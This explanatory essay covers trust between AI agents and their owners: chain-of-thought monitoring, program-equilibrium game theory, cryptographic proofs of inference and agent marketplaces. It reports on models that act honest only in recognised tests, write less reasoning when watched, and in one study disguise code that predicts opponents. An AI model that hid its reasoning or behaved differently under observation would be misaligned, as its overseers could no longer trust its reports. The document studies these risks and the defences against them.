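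The paper *Monitoring Monitorability* found that monitors did better when they read a model's reasoning than when they saw only its actions. Longer reasoning was typically easier to monitor. The leading models at the time could generally, though not perfectly, be monitored this way.

Reading an adviser's reasoning can determine whether a check works. Suppose a thieving adviser recognises 30% of Alice's simulations and acts honest in them. That is above the limit of one in six, so theft is worthwhile and the deal fails. If someone who reads its reasoning can detect the pretence half the time, the thief goes undetected in only 15% of simulations, and checking works again. If the reader can detect it only a third of the time, the figure is 20% and the deal fails again. A modest loss of visibility into the reasoning could therefore have a large effect.

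AISI's tests suggest that AI systems are becoming harder to monitor. In *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, the technical report behind the December findings, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) conclude that many of the properties that make monitoring possible are weakening, some faster than they had expected. AISI's summary for general readers, *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), explains that developers commonly use one AI system to monitor another by reviewing its actions and written reasoning.

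One reason for the decline is that models need to write down less of their reasoning. AISI tested how hard a mathematics problem models could solve without writing any working, and measured difficulty by how long a strong competition student would take. According to 凤凰网科技, earlier models managed problems of at most about six minutes, while OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra managed problems of about 40 minutes. Mathematics is only a stand-in, since nobody knows how many minutes of thought it takes to decide to steal from a client. But if a model can make that decision without writing anything, the absence of suspicious reasoning in its written working is weak evidence of good intentions.

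Models have also become better at leaving particular things out of their reasoning when told to, though they still struggle to do so over tens of thousands of words. AISI tested this only with explicit instructions and gave no figures for how often it happens in ordinary use. In OpenAI's own tests, agents wrote noticeably less reasoning when told that a monitor was watching. Alice would therefore learn more from reasoning that the adviser doesn't expect anyone to read, but the adviser may have read that people check such reasoning.

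AISI still considers monitoring useful, especially when misbehaviour is hard to hide or takes a lot of reasoning. How much that helps Alice depends on what she is worried about. An adviser that has to plan for weeks to disguise a theft will probably write a lot, but it may need no written reasoning to choose a fund that pays a commission over a slightly better one.

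## Agents that can read each other's decision rules

Alice could look inside her adviser, but not vice versa. When two programs deal with each other, each can read the other's code before it acts. This can lead selfish agents to cooperate even in a single round of the prisoner's dilemma.

Suppose Alice and her friend Ben each own a program that picks investments, and each program holds research the other could use. Each owner starts with $1,000. Sending the research costs the sender $1,000 and is worth $2,000 to the recipient. The programs decide at the same time whether to send their research, and they will never deal again. The results are as follows, in thousands of dollars, with Alice's first.

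| | Ben's program sends | Ben's program withholds |
|---|---|---|
| Alice's program sends | 2, 2 | 0, 3 |
| Alice's program withholds | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |

Sending is cooperation and withholding is defection. Whatever Ben's program does, Alice is better off by 1 if hers defects. Ben is in the same position, so both programs defect and each owner ends up with 1 instead of 2.

In the savings game, Alice needed to be 80% sure that the adviser was honest. Here, even if she were certain that Ben's program would cooperate, she would earn more by defecting, so a perfect prediction of his program wouldn't lead her to cooperate.

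In *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma*, Barasz, Christiano and colleagues (2014) trace one proposed way out of the dilemma to the 1960s, when Anatol Rapoport argued that two players who know each other to be rational should cooperate, because each will reason as the other does and reach the same decision. The argument is controversial because Alice changing her mind doesn't cause Ben to change his. If they act through programs that read each other, however, a change in Alice's program can change what Ben's program does.

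### Cooperating with exact copies

In 2004 the computer scientist Moshe Tennenholtz studied games in which each player submits a program. Each program receives the other's source code and then chooses an action. A pair of programs is a program equilibrium if neither player could gain by submitting a different one.

His best-known example is a program that cooperates if the other program is an exact copy of itself and otherwise defects. If Alice and Ben both submit it, each earns 2. If Ben submits anything else, Alice's program defects and he earns at most 1, so he has no reason to switch.

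This works only because Alice has handed the decision to her program. If she read Ben's code and then chose for herself, she would see that his program was going to cooperate and would take the 3. Ben would expect this and submit a program that defects. Her program can't make that switch, because its code fixes how it responds to Ben's. The arrangement therefore combines information with compulsion, and gives Alice assurance rather than a reason to trust Ben.

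A program that cooperates only with exact copies of itself will cooperate with almost no other program. Critch (2016) points out in *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* that two such programs defect against each other if one has an added comment, or if one is written in C++ and the other in Python. If ten communities of equal size each used their own version, a program would meet a copy of itself once in ten encounters and earn 1.1 on average, barely more than by always defecting. Programmers could add a list of other acceptable programs, but someone would have to examine each one beforehand.

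### Cooperating when there is a proof

Barasz and colleagues study a more flexible program called FairBot, which cooperates if it can prove that the other program will cooperate with it. No other program can exploit FairBot as long as its proof system is sound, because it never cooperates without such a proof.

Two FairBots cooperate when they meet. This is not obvious, because each program's search seems to depend on the other's, which suggests that both searches fail and both programs defect. Critch asked dozens of mathematicians and computer scientists what the two programs would do, and all of them got it wrong at first.

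The reason is a theorem that the logician Martin Löb published in 1955. If a formal system such as the standard axioms of arithmetic can prove "if P is provable, then P is true", Löb's theorem says that it can also prove P. The argument for two FairBots then goes like this:

1. Let P be the statement that both programs cooperate.
2. If P is provable, then it is provable that Alice's program cooperates, and likewise that Ben's does.
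3. Each program cooperates if it can prove that the other will, so both cooperate and P is true.
4. Steps 2 and 3 follow from the programs' code, so the formal system can prove "if P is provable, then P is true".
5. By Löb's theorem, the system can prove P. Both programs find the proof and cooperate.

No similar argument leads to mutual defection, because FairBot acts on proofs of cooperation and doesn't look for proofs of defection.

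A real program can't search forever, so Critch proved a version of the theorem for proofs of limited length. Two FairBots cooperate if the limit is high enough, even if different people wrote them in different languages. Otherwise they find no proof and defect.

FairBot also cooperates with a program that cooperates with everyone, and so earns 2 when it could have earned 3. Barasz and colleagues regard this as a fault and designed PrudentBot, which also requires a proof that the other program would defect against one that always defects before cooperating with it. PrudentBot cooperates with itself and with FairBot, but exploits unconditional cooperators. They justify this by comparing an unconditional cooperator to a cold virus that could mutate into something worse but doesn't. People don't feel obliged to repay the virus by infecting their friends. The comparison is less convincing if the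 unconditional cooperator is a trusting person.

No program does best against every possible opponent, because someone can always write an opponent that rewards or punishes programs for an arbitrary feature of their code. Barasz and colleagues give the example of TrollBot, which cooperates with a program only if it can prove that the program would cooperate with one that always defects.

Proof is also hard to use outside simple cases. Lin, Zhu and colleagues note in *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (2025) that no general method can verify the behaviour of every program. Many modern AI systems are neural networks, whose behaviour depends on millions of numbers that mean little to another agent. A FairBot that can't prove anything about such a system will defect against it, however cooperative the system is.

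### Simulating, with an occasional leap of faith

Alice's program could instead run Ben's to see what it does. But if Ben's program works the same way, it runs hers, which runs his again, and neither ever reaches a decision.

Oesterheld (2018), in *Robust program equilibrium*, found a simple way to end the regress. With a small probability, a program cooperates without simulating the other program. Otherwise, it simulates how the other program would respond to it and copies that response. When two such programs meet, one of the nested simulations eventually cooperates without running another. The program that ran that simulation copies it, the one above copies that, and so on up to the real decision, so both programs always cooperate.

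The probability can't be too high, or defectors will take advantage. Suppose Alice submits this program and Ben submits one that cooperates with hers with probability *q*. Her program cooperates with probability ε + (1 − ε)*q*. Ben starts with 1, pays 1 whenever his program cooperates and gains 2 whenever hers does, so on average he earns

1 − *q* + 2[ε + (1 − ε)*q*] = 1 + 2ε + (1 − 2ε)*q*.

If ε is below 1/2, Ben's payoff rises with *q*, so he does best by always cooperating, which earns him 2. If ε is above 1/2, he does best by always defecting, which earns him 1 + 2ε. Always defecting would earn him 1.2 if ε were 10%, for example, and 2.2 if it were 60%.

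A lower ε gives defectors less but takes longer. Each decision needs 1/ε program runs on average, which is 10 runs when ε is 10% and 100 runs when it is 1%. The forum post *A failed solution to open-source game theory* mentions potentially long run times as a drawback.

Oesterheld's program resembles a player in a repeated game who copies the other's last move. Each simulation takes the place of an earlier round, so the programs get the benefit of a long relationship from a single meeting. Similarly, 1 − ε takes the place of δ, the value of next year's income in Alice's repeated dealings with her adviser. In a repeated version of this prisoner's dilemma, δ must be at least 1/2 for selfish players to keep cooperating, which is the same condition as an ε of at most 1/2.

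Simulation doesn't require anyone to understand the other program, so it can work on a neural network. But, like Alice's checks on her adviser, it fails if the other program recognises simulations too often. Suppose Ben's program recognises a proportion *r* of simulations and cooperates in those, but defects otherwise, including in the real game. On average, he earns 1 + 2[ε + (1 − ε)*r*]. If ε is 20%, cheating earns him more than cooperating once his program recognises more than 37.5% of simulations.

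Programs of different designs can often cooperate. *A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria* (2022) shows that Oesterheld's program and FairBot cooperate with each other. But some versions of PrudentBot cooperate only with programs that reliably defect against defectors. A version that requires them to do so at least 95% of the time will reject an Oesterheld program that cooperates 10% of the time without checking the other program.

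Simulation causes more problems in groups of three. If each program simulates the two others, every run starts 2(1 − ε) new ones on average. This is more than one whenever ε is below 1/2, so the simulations can multiply without end. It can also be unclear which program to punish. If Ben's program defects in a simulation run by Alice's, it may only be punishing a third program for defecting.

*Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* (Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2024) solves both problems by giving all the programs the same list of random numbers. Each program can work out from the list how many imaginary rounds have gone before. When a program simulates the others, it passes on a shortened list, which places them in earlier rounds. The simulations then have to stop, and each program can see who defected first. Cooper and colleagues prove that without shared random numbers,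 programs based on simulation can't sustain every outcome that Tennenholtz's can.

### Promises that depend on other promises

People and institutions can do something similar without code if they can make binding promises. In the prisoner's dilemma, a player can promise to cooperate only if the other player makes the same promise, which gives the other player a reason to make it. An unconditional promise to cooperate would not help, because the other player would accept it and defect.

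According to *Conditional strategy equilibrium* (2021), the idea goes back at least to the economist Thomas Schelling, who argued in 1956 that a bargainer can gain by committing to a conditional choice, which could be a threat or an offer. In *Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games*, DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé (2025) suggest that countries negotiating over the climate could write bills that bind them only if other countries pass bills with certain terms.

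In 2010 Adam Kalai, Ehud Kalai, Ehud Lehrer and Dov Samet proved a "commitment folk theorem" for two-player games. Conditional commitments can sustain any pair of average payoffs that the players could reach together, provided each gets at least what they could secure alone. The commitments are voluntary, because either player can still play the original game without making one.

In the prisoner's dilemma, each player can secure 1 by defecting. The theorem therefore covers the outcome in which both earn 2, mutual defection, and an outcome in which Alice earns 1 and Ben 2.5. It proves that cooperation can be stable, but it does not guarantee that the players will reach it or share the gains fairly.

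Zhu, Subramanian and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Negotiate via Voluntary Commitment*, object that players may be unwilling or unable to reveal their whole strategy or source code. They instead have each player propose only its own next action. Both players see the proposals and say whether they agree. If both agree, the environment holds them to their proposals. Otherwise, each chooses freely. In the prisoner's dilemma, this makes mutual cooperation an equilibrium. Alice then learns much less about Ben's program, but she needs an outside system to enforce the agreement.

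### Revealing a secret on conditions

Both sides know the payoffs in the examples so far, but private information can also prevent a good deal. Suppose an adviser offers Alice a piece of software that costs nothing to copy. It is equally likely to be worth $40,000 or $100,000 to her, and only she knows which. At a price of $40,000 she always buys. At $100,000 she buys half the time, which brings the adviser $50,000 on average. The adviser therefore asks for $100,000, and half the time the two miss a sale that could have benefited both.

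Alice gains nothing by telling the adviser what the software is worth to her, because the adviser would charge that amount. But if each of them uses a program to handle the sale, Alice's program could reveal the figure only to a program whose code sets the price at 80% of it. The sale then always goes ahead. The adviser earns $56,000 on average instead of $50,000, and Alice keeps either $8,000 or $20,000 instead of nothing.

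DiGiovanni and Clifton's *Commitment games with conditional information disclosure* studies agents that can make this kind of commitment. These agents can share a secret with less fear that the other side will use it to drive a harder bargain. However, the information has to be verifiable, because if Alice's program could lie, it would always claim the lower figure and pay $32,000.

### Programs written by language models

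Early attempts to have programs analyse each other went badly. *The Open-Strategy Dictator Game* (Glass, 2026) describes a 2013 tournament in which programs played the prisoner's dilemma after receiving each other's source code. The top three programs ignored their opponents' code and played at random.

Language models have made such analysis much more practical. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025), in *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, asked models to predict whether each of 239 human-written programs for the repeated prisoner's dilemma would cooperate for ten rounds with an opponent that always cooperated. The most accurate model, OpenAI's o4-mini, was right 88% of the time with comments and strategy names removed, and 84.2% of the time with nearly every name in the code replaced by random text. Its predictions therefore depended mostly on the code's logic rather than on labels. Models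 made more mistakes with programs that behaved randomly.

Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner then had the model Kimi K2 write programs that played against each other. They instructed some agents simply to maximise their score, others to do so as cooperatively as possible, and a third group to deceive their opponents whenever it helped. After each ten-round match, each agent saw its opponent's code and could rewrite its own. The agents played ten matches in each of ten runs, both in the prisoner's dilemma and in a game about collecting coins on a grid.

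The deceptive agents tried to exploit their opponents most often and were the only ones to use feints frequently, but they didn't do much better than their opponents. The cooperative agents wrote mostly defensive programs and lost only moderately to the others.

In one coin game, a deceptive agent planned a program that would predict its opponent's next move. The agent asked for a decoy function that looked like a simple rule and told the programmer never to mention simulation or looking ahead. The finished program had no decoy, but its prediction code used bland names such as "score_after". Someone skimming the code might have missed the prediction, but a careful reader could have found it, because the steps for making it had to be in the code.

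Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner simulated a population in which successful types of agent became more common, to see which would last. In the coin game, the agents that only maximised their score took over. In the prisoner's dilemma, a population of cooperative agents was stable, but so was a population of deceptive ones.

They also tested a looser form of Tennenholtz's idea by asking another model, DeepSeek-V3, to write programs that cooperated with similar programs. Two agents wrote their programs without first seeing each other's. Over ten runs of 20 rounds, the programs cooperated in 85.5% of moves, and in 305 of 306 cases after a round of mutual cooperation. Cooperation may therefore not require exact copies, though these programs could also learn from earlier rounds, which players in a single prisoner's dilemma can't do.

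### Nine strategies in plain English

Glass replaced code with short written strategies, one of which is just "I always SHARE." In each round, one player, the dictator, has 60 units and either splits them equally with the other player or takes them all. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 reads both players' strategies and determines what the dictator's strategy requires.

Each of nine strategies played as dictator against every strategy, including itself, which made 81 decisions. The table lists how many strategies each one shared with and how many shared with it.

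| Strategy | Whom it shares with | Shared with | Received from | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mirror | anyone who would share with it | 8 | 8 | 59.1 |
| Cooperation coalition | cooperators, unless they are too generous | 3 | 7 | 59.0 |
| Chivalry | anyone who would share with an unconditional sharer | 5 | 7 | 57.7 |
| Conditional cooperator | those who reciprocate | 7 | 7 | 56.3 |
| Anti-exploiter | those who seem kind or cooperative | 8 | 7 | 55.6 |
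| Universalizability | those whose copies would share with each other | 8 | 7 | 55.6 |
| Intelligence | those whose choices depend on whom they face | 7 | 6 | 52.9 |
| Generous | everyone | 9 | 5 | 48.1 |
| Selfish | nobody | 0 | 1 | 40.4 |

The scores assume that each extra unit is worth less than the one before. Glass gives *v* units a value of ln(1 + *v*), where ln is the natural logarithm. Taking all 60 units is worth ln 61, or 4.11, and taking half is worth ln 31, or 3.43. A dictator loses 0.68 by sharing, while the recipient gains 3.43, about 5.07 times as much. A strategy therefore gains overall from sharing with five others if this leads one more dictator to share with it.

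This is why Selfish came last. It saved 0.68 each time it refused to share, but only Generous shared with it. Generous also did poorly, because four strategies took from it. The bottom six of the nine strategies were weakly dominated, meaning that for each, another strategy did at least as well against every opponent and better against at least one.

When two other models served as judges, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol matched the original judge on 79 of the 81 decisions (97.5%), and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 matched it on 78 (96.3%). The disagreements were all about borderline cases, such as whether a strategy was too generous to selfish players.

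The cooperation also depends partly on the judge. When Mirror meets itself, each side shares only if the other would, so both could share or both could take without breaking the rule. The judge chose sharing, apparently because whoever wrote such a rule probably meant it to be friendly. A suspicious judge could apply the same rule and have both sides take.

Glass introduces the game with an advanced civilisation that meets a weaker one, but every strategy in the tournament plays dictator and recipient equally often. Selfish does badly because it is sometimes the recipient. A player who was always the dictator would lose 0.68 by each act of sharing and gain nothing in return, so the result doesn't give a permanently stronger party a selfish reason to share. Against Mirror, sharing benefits a player only if they expect to be the recipient in at least about one round in six. If each extra unit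 were worth as much as the last, sharing wouldn't increase the players' combined payoff.

### When both sides hold out

Agents that understand each other perfectly can still fail to agree. DiGiovanni and colleagues give the example of two AI assistants arranging a meeting for their owners, Alice and Ben. Alice gets a payoff of 3 from the first time slot and 1 from the second, and Ben gets the reverse. A third slot gives each of them 1. If the assistants choose different slots, there is no meeting and both owners get nothing.

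Alice could submit a program that always demands the first slot, or a flexible one that gives way if Ben's program always demands the second and otherwise asks for the first. If Ben submits a flexible program with probability *p*, demanding earns Alice 3*p* on average. Flexibility earns her 1 − *p*, because two flexible programs each ask for their own favourite and don't meet. She therefore does better by demanding if *p* is above 25%. If Ben reasons the same way, both programs make demands and nobody meets. The programs can read each other's code, but only after Alice and Ben can no longer change their choices.

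As a partial remedy, DiGiovanni and colleagues propose programs that can renegotiate. Each program works out what would happen if both followed their original plans. If the result is bad for both and the two programs accept the same improvement, they switch to it. For example, the assistants could agree in advance to replace any clash with the third slot. Each owner prefers a program that can renegotiate, under fairly mild assumptions about what the players believe, including that nobody punishes a program for this ability. The remedy ensures that Alice and Ben meet, but doesn't guarantee either of them a favourite slot.

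Readable programs can also make threats more credible. In the prisoner's dilemma, Ben could submit a program that cooperates 51% of the time if Alice's program always cooperates, and otherwise always defects. If Alice gives in, she earns 1.02 on average, slightly more than the 1 she would earn by refusing, while Ben earns 2.49. Parfit worried about people who gain by being known to carry out their threats, and anyone who can read Ben's program knows that it will carry out his. If Alice has already submitted a program that rejects unequal terms, Ben does better by offering equal ones. But if they make their demands at the same time, both programs defect.

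### Misreading and substitution

Cooperation can survive a good deal of honest misreading. Suppose Alice and Ben each have a program that tries to cooperate only with conditional cooperators. It mistakes a conditional cooperator for a cheat with probability *m*, and a cheat for a conditional cooperator with probability *f*. If Ben keeps his program, he earns 2 − *m* on average. If he replaces it with one that always defects, he earns 1 + 2*f*. Cheating therefore doesn't pay as long as

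*m* + 2*f* ≤ 1.

If both kinds of mistake happen 12% of the time, roughly o4-mini's overall error rate, Ben earns 1.88 by cooperating and 1.24 by cheating. But cheats may design their programs to mislead readers, and if they raise *f* above 44%, Ben earns more by cheating. A test on programs that weren't written to fool anyone is little guide to how often misleading ones would succeed.

Gauthier's conditional cooperators had the same difficulty with people who were hard to read. In Glass's game, a strategy loses more by being misread than by misreading others. It loses 3.43 when a dictator wrongly takes from it, about five times what it loses by sharing once too often. An honest agent therefore has good reason to use a simple rule that others will interpret correctly, even if a more complicated one would make slightly better decisions.

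All of this assumes that each side runs the code it shows the other. Barasz and colleagues call the perfectly reliable exchange of source code the most artificial part of their setting. If Ben can show Alice a cooperative program and secretly run one that defects, he earns 3 instead of 2.

Alice earns 2 if the code is genuine, 0 if it is a decoy, and 1 if she refuses to take part. She should therefore go ahead only if she is at least 50% sure that the code is genuine, whereas in the ordinary prisoner's dilemma no amount of confidence in Ben would justify cooperating. But a selfish Ben will show her a decoy whenever he can do so undetected, so she needs evidence of which program is running.

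## Proofs, credentials and records between deployed AI agents

Anyone whose AI agent deals with a stranger's agent has the same problem Alice had with Ben, and such dealings are already common. *Trust Without Trusting* (Kroehl, 2026) cites a marketplace where 69,000 automated agents had carried out 165 million transactions worth $50 million. The average transaction was worth about 30 cents, so any check on it has to be very cheap.

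Suppose Alice is considering investing in a company. Her buying agent looks for another agent to read 3,000 pages of the company's accounts and contracts. A firm she has never heard of offers one that will do it for $10, using a large and well-tested model. A correct reading leaves Alice $250 better off after paying, and a wrong one costs her $1,000. Hiring the agent is therefore worthwhile only if the chance of a correct reading is above 80%, the same threshold as in the savings game.

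The large model is right 92% of the time and costs the seller about $4 to run. The seller could secretly use a small model that is right 55% of the time and costs $1. Alice gains $150 on average if the seller uses the large model and loses $312.50 on average if the seller uses the small one, so she should buy only if she is at least 68% sure that the seller will use the large one. If 60% of sellers use the large model and she can't tell which ones do, she would lose $35 on average by buying.

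Her agent can ask for five kinds of evidence.

| Evidence | What goes in | What the check establishes | Cost | What it leaves unproved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Signed credential | a statement about the agent, signed by an issuer | the issuer made the statement and nobody has altered it | little to check, more for the issuer to investigate | whether the statement is true |
| Hardware attestation | fingerprints of a program and its reply, signed by a chip | which program produced the reply | special hardware and a new signature for each reply | whether the program does its job well |
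| Proof of computation | a model's fingerprint, a prompt, a random seed and a reply | this model gives this reply to this prompt | up to 50 times the original computing time in one recent system | whether the reply is correct |
| Deposit | money and a rule for forfeiting it | what the seller will lose after a proven breach | money tied up, and someone to judge disputes | whether anyone will detect a breach |
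| Reputation record | signed reports of past deals | these parties reported these deals | time to build up a record | whether the next deal will be similar |

### One purchase, five checks

A credential is a statement about an agent, with a signature that anyone can check. In Kroehl's system, each agent has an identifier linked to a secret key, and a credential lists what the agent's owner allows it to do. One sample credential lets a shopping agent make up to 20 requests an hour between 8 am and 8 pm, and restricts it to dealing with parties whose trust score is at least 60. A buyer's agent can check that the selling agent belongs to the firm it names, and the selling agent can check that the buyer has authorised the purchase.

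An agent with genuine authority can still misuse it. In their survey *Blockchain Empowered Trustworthy Agent Networks*, Zhu, Li and colleagues (2026) note that authorisation often fails even when every credential is valid, because misleading text has steered an authorised agent away from its owner's goal.

Hardware attestation relies on processors with a sealed area that even the computer's owner can't tamper with. The chip computes a fingerprint of the program loaded there and signs it. In *Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents and What (Not) to Trust from It* (2026), the program is a guardrail, a filter on everything that enters or leaves an agent. The developer's agent runs behind this filter and stays private. With each reply, the user receives a signed fingerprint of the filter, the prompt and the reply, and compares it with the published code. The signature would still be valid if the filter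 missed half of what it was meant to catch. A seller could also attest to a program that loads only the large model.

The seller can also prove mathematically that a particular model gave an exact reply to a prompt, using a system described in *Sable* (Solberg, 2026). The seller first publishes a fingerprint of the model's weights. Someone else has to supply the random seed. Otherwise, the seller could try many seeds and pick the most convenient reply. For a request of 4,096 tokens (a few thousand words) to a model with 32 billion parameters, the proof takes up about 135 megabytes and costs 6.4 cents. A single processor core can check it in 19 seconds.

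If each page needs one such request, proving all 3,000 would cost $192 on a $10 sale. But Alice's agent can wait for the replies and then pick 30 pages at random for the seller to prove, which costs $1.92. If the seller used the small model on one page in ten, the sample has a 96% chance of including at least one of those pages. The seller almost certainly could not prove that page, because the large model would have replied differently.

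The proofs in Solberg's system reveal more than the truth of the claim, so they are not zero-knowledge. About 20,000 of them would reveal a secret model's weights, so Solberg recommends the system for models whose weights are public. Anthropic's FlashProve hides the weights. Solberg reports that FlashProve has handled a model with 400 billion parameters, with proofs of about 19 megabytes, but that by default each proof covers only one token. FlashProve also can't detect that a seller has cut a reply short. Its published fingerprint can be used for only a limited number of proofs before it risks exposing the weights. *FlashProve-Next* (2026) removes this limit by using a new mask for the weights in every proof.

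Cheaper methods exist. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) reports that an earlier zero-knowledge system took 388 seconds to prove one use of a model with 7 billion parameters. The paper's lighter method records and checks the computation in milliseconds because it reveals only the values along a path through the network. A seller who changes a small part of the computation should therefore be more likely to escape notice. *TensorCommitments* (2026) adds only about 1% to the running time. Sellers could afford that in a market where the average sale is 30 cents, whereas a 6.4-cent proof would take about a fifth of the price.

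A deposit gives the seller something to lose. Using the small model saves the seller at most $3, so if the random sample is almost sure to expose the substitution, a deposit of a little over $3 is enough to deter the seller. Without proofs, Alice might find out only when her investment failed, and be able to show the cause in only one case out of 100. By the same rule as for fines, the deposit would then have to be $300. Neither deposit would cover her $1,000 loss. And if the same $300 backs 500 sales, the seller could save $1,500 by cheating every buyer, so Alice's agent also needs to know what other sales the deposit backs.

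A program can seize the deposit automatically if the seller fails to supply a valid proof. But if the large model ran and misread the accounts, somebody has to decide whether the seller broke the agreement. Zhu and colleagues similarly point out that automatic payment can prove that money moved but not that the work was good.

Finally, Alice's agent can look up the seller's past jobs. If 60% of sellers use the large model, a seller with one correct reading for an earlier customer has a 72% chance of using it, and a seller with three has an 88% chance. That is enough for Alice to buy, as long as the customers were real. In Kroehl's system, both parties must sign the record of a deal, and an agent loses standing if its endorsements come from fewer than three lines of business. An owner's violations also carry over to any new agent they register. But if there is a 30% chance that the seller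 has switched to the small model since those three jobs, the chance that it uses the large model falls from 88% to 61%, and Alice should decline.

### Advertised skills as a market for lemons

Most selling agents offer much less evidence than this. The common protocols that agents use to call each other, such as MCP and A2A, let an agent list its skills and explain how to request them, but they have no field for how often it succeeds. *Capability Advertisement as a Market for Lemons* (Mittal, 2026) compares this with a problem the economist George Akerlof described in 1970. Buyers who can't tell a good used car from a bad one, or "lemon", will pay only an average price. Owners of good cars then stop selling, which lowers the average.

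In Alice's market, a seller earns $6 from a job done with the large model and $9 from one done with the small model. If buyers can't tell which model was used, sellers have an incentive to use the small one. Once fewer than 68% of sellers use the large model, Alice stops buying, and the honest sellers lose her business too.

Mittal proposes that agents publish claims that buyers can check. An agent might state that it is right 91% of the time on a named test, that its accuracy falls on documents longer than 8,000 tokens, and that the claim covers one version of the model for 30 days. Buyers would also give the agent tasks whose answers they already know, and record how each job turned out. Honest advertising can be stable only if the extra cost to an incapable seller of pretending to be capable is greater than what it gains by pretending.

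A firm that owns only the small model gains $9 from each job it wins by pretending, since nobody would knowingly hire it. If a certificate lasts for 100 jobs, getting one dishonestly must cost at least $900 more than getting one honestly. If it lasts for ten, $90 is enough. Short-lived certificates are easier to protect, but honest sellers have to pay for more frequent renewals out of a profit of $6 a job.

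The reliabilities of 92% and 55% come from Mittal's simulation, in which half the sellers started out investing in reliability. When buyers accepted claims at face value, almost no sellers were investing after a few rounds. When *c* was 1.5 times *g*, about 58% of sellers invested and buyers could find them, so the work buyers received was right nearly 92% of the time. The outcome changed exactly where *c* overtook *g*. Mittal used no real language models and chose the reliabilities himself, so the simulation illustrates the theory but doesn't show how large the effect would be in a real market.

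Mistakes also accumulate when agents subcontract. If three agents in a row are each right 85% of the time, and their errors are independent, the final result is right 61% of the time. With five agents that are each right 55% of the time, that falls to 5%.

### When a seller should prove its pricing rule

If the seller had no competitors, its agent could base the price on what it knew about Alice, much as an adviser could charge confident clients more. Xie (2026), in *When Pricing Agents Meet Buying Agents*, analyses what happens when both sides have given their agents a rule about fair prices. The seller's agent promises to leave the buyer a share η of what it thinks the purchase is worth, *m*ₛ. The buyer's agent insists on a share σ of its own estimate, *m*ᵦ. They can trade only if

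(1 − η)*m*ₛ ≤ (1 − σ)*m*ᵦ.

A reading by the large model is worth $160 to Alice on average, before subtracting its price. If her agent must keep 20% of that value for her, it will pay at most $128. Suppose the selling agent also promises to leave her 20% but estimates that the reading is worth $200 to her. It asks for $160, so there is no sale, although $100 would have suited both sides.

Proving that the selling agent followed its pricing rule wouldn't help, because nobody doubts that it did. Xie calls such a proof execution attestation and contrasts it with signal attestation, which proves what information the seller had. If Alice's agent concluded from that information that the reading was worth $200, it would pay $160. Execution attestation protects Alice from a seller that breaks its pricing rule, but signal attestation may only lead her to pay more. Xie therefore finds that sellers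 may supply too much verification as well as too little.

Proof can also make both sides less defensive. In one of Xie's examples, the buyer insists on keeping 25% of the value and the seller charges whatever its agent can get. Once the seller can prove restraint, it limits its prices and the buyer accepts keeping 5%. Xie assumes that proof makes restraint five times as valuable to the seller's future business, so the example shows only that such a change is possible.

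Xie makes four predictions but has no data to test them. Proof of the pricing rule should matter most when the seller knows much more than the buyer. Xie expects sellers to adopt verification first where customers buy often or spend a lot. Lasting identities should restrain sellers more when future business is valuable, and reputation should carry more weight when it comes from verified purchases. If the prediction about adoption is right, verification will come first where repeat business already gives sellers a reason to be honest. It may come last for people making small, one-time purchases, even though they may need it more.

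### Checking the owner of the marketplace

A marketplace could require every seller to provide evidence, but Alice would then depend on its owner to apply the rules fairly. Kroehl's proposal is to publish the data in permanent storage so that anyone can repeat the calculation. The network-wide evidence would count only if five conditions held at once:

- 31 days have passed since the thresholds were fixed, without a valid objection.
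- At least 101 organisations that rely on the system have passed a check for fake identities.
- They belong to at least four independent groups.
- No organisation has more than 10% of the voting weight.
- No group has more than 33%.

Someone who got 101 invented companies through the identity check would still have to make them look independent, because the calculation merges organisations with heavily overlapping endorsements into one group, however they describe themselves. Anyone can run the calculation, so nobody has to trust an official counter.

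These conditions measure how widely and evenly organisations have adopted the system, but checking whether a marketplace treated a particular seller correctly requires separate signed records of each decision. Kroehl, whose company runs the system, acknowledges other limits. In June 2026 its registry held only dozens of agents, and one organisation controlled it. The network-wide calculation worked only on a test network with lower thresholds, such as 11 organisations instead of 101. Nobody had yet tested the defences against fake identities under serious attack.

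Many proposals are at a similar stage. Zhu and colleagues cover research from 1980 to 2026 and concentrate on blockchains, shared records that no single party can quietly rewrite. They find mostly designs, early protocols and preprints, and list six areas that need work:

- keeping identities, skills and permissions up to date, including after somebody withdraws them
- turning what a user wants into limits that software can enforce
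- finding evidence that a message is true, as well as evidence that nobody has altered it
- explaining how a group of agents reached a result, and which of them caused a mistake
- connecting payment with the quality of the work, and with compensation and legal responsibility
- building common tests, since most experiments measure speed, cost or a single kind of attack

Alice's purchase could pass all five checks and still have several of these problems. For example, her agent might buy an accurate reading of the wrong company's accounts.

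### Trusted agents learn too much

Evidence that makes agents trust each other more can also cause problems. *The Trust Paradox in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (Xu, Qi and colleagues, 2025) reports on 1,488 conversations in which one agent held sensitive information and another needed its help. The 19 scenarios included a company, a deep-sea expedition and a colony on Mars. The researchers varied how much the first agent was supposed to trust the second, and counted how often the first revealed more than it should have.

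| Model | Low trust | Default trust | High trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT | 5% | 34% | 41% |
| DeepSeek | 12% | 42% | 50% |
| Qwen | 13% | 37% | 56% |
| Llama-3-8B | 5% | 22% | 71% |

Xu and colleagues report that agents also completed more tasks when they trusted each other more. But the three success rates they give for Llama-3-8B are identical to its over-disclosure rates, so it is unclear how much coordination improved. They also set the level of trust partly by loosening the rules on disclosure, so some of the increase in disclosure is built into the experiment. Some of the disclosures seem reasonable. In one scenario, a manager needs an employee's help to save gold from a burning warehouse, and the strictest version of the measure counts giving the employee the door code as a leak.

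Two defences reduced over-disclosure at high trust. Splitting secrets among several agents, so that no single agent could reveal everything, cut Llama-3-8B's rate from 71% to 38% and DeepSeek's from 50% to 39%. But it raised both rates at low trust, apparently because the agents had to exchange more messages. Adding a guardian agent to supervise the conversation cut the high-trust rates to 36% and 40%, respectively.

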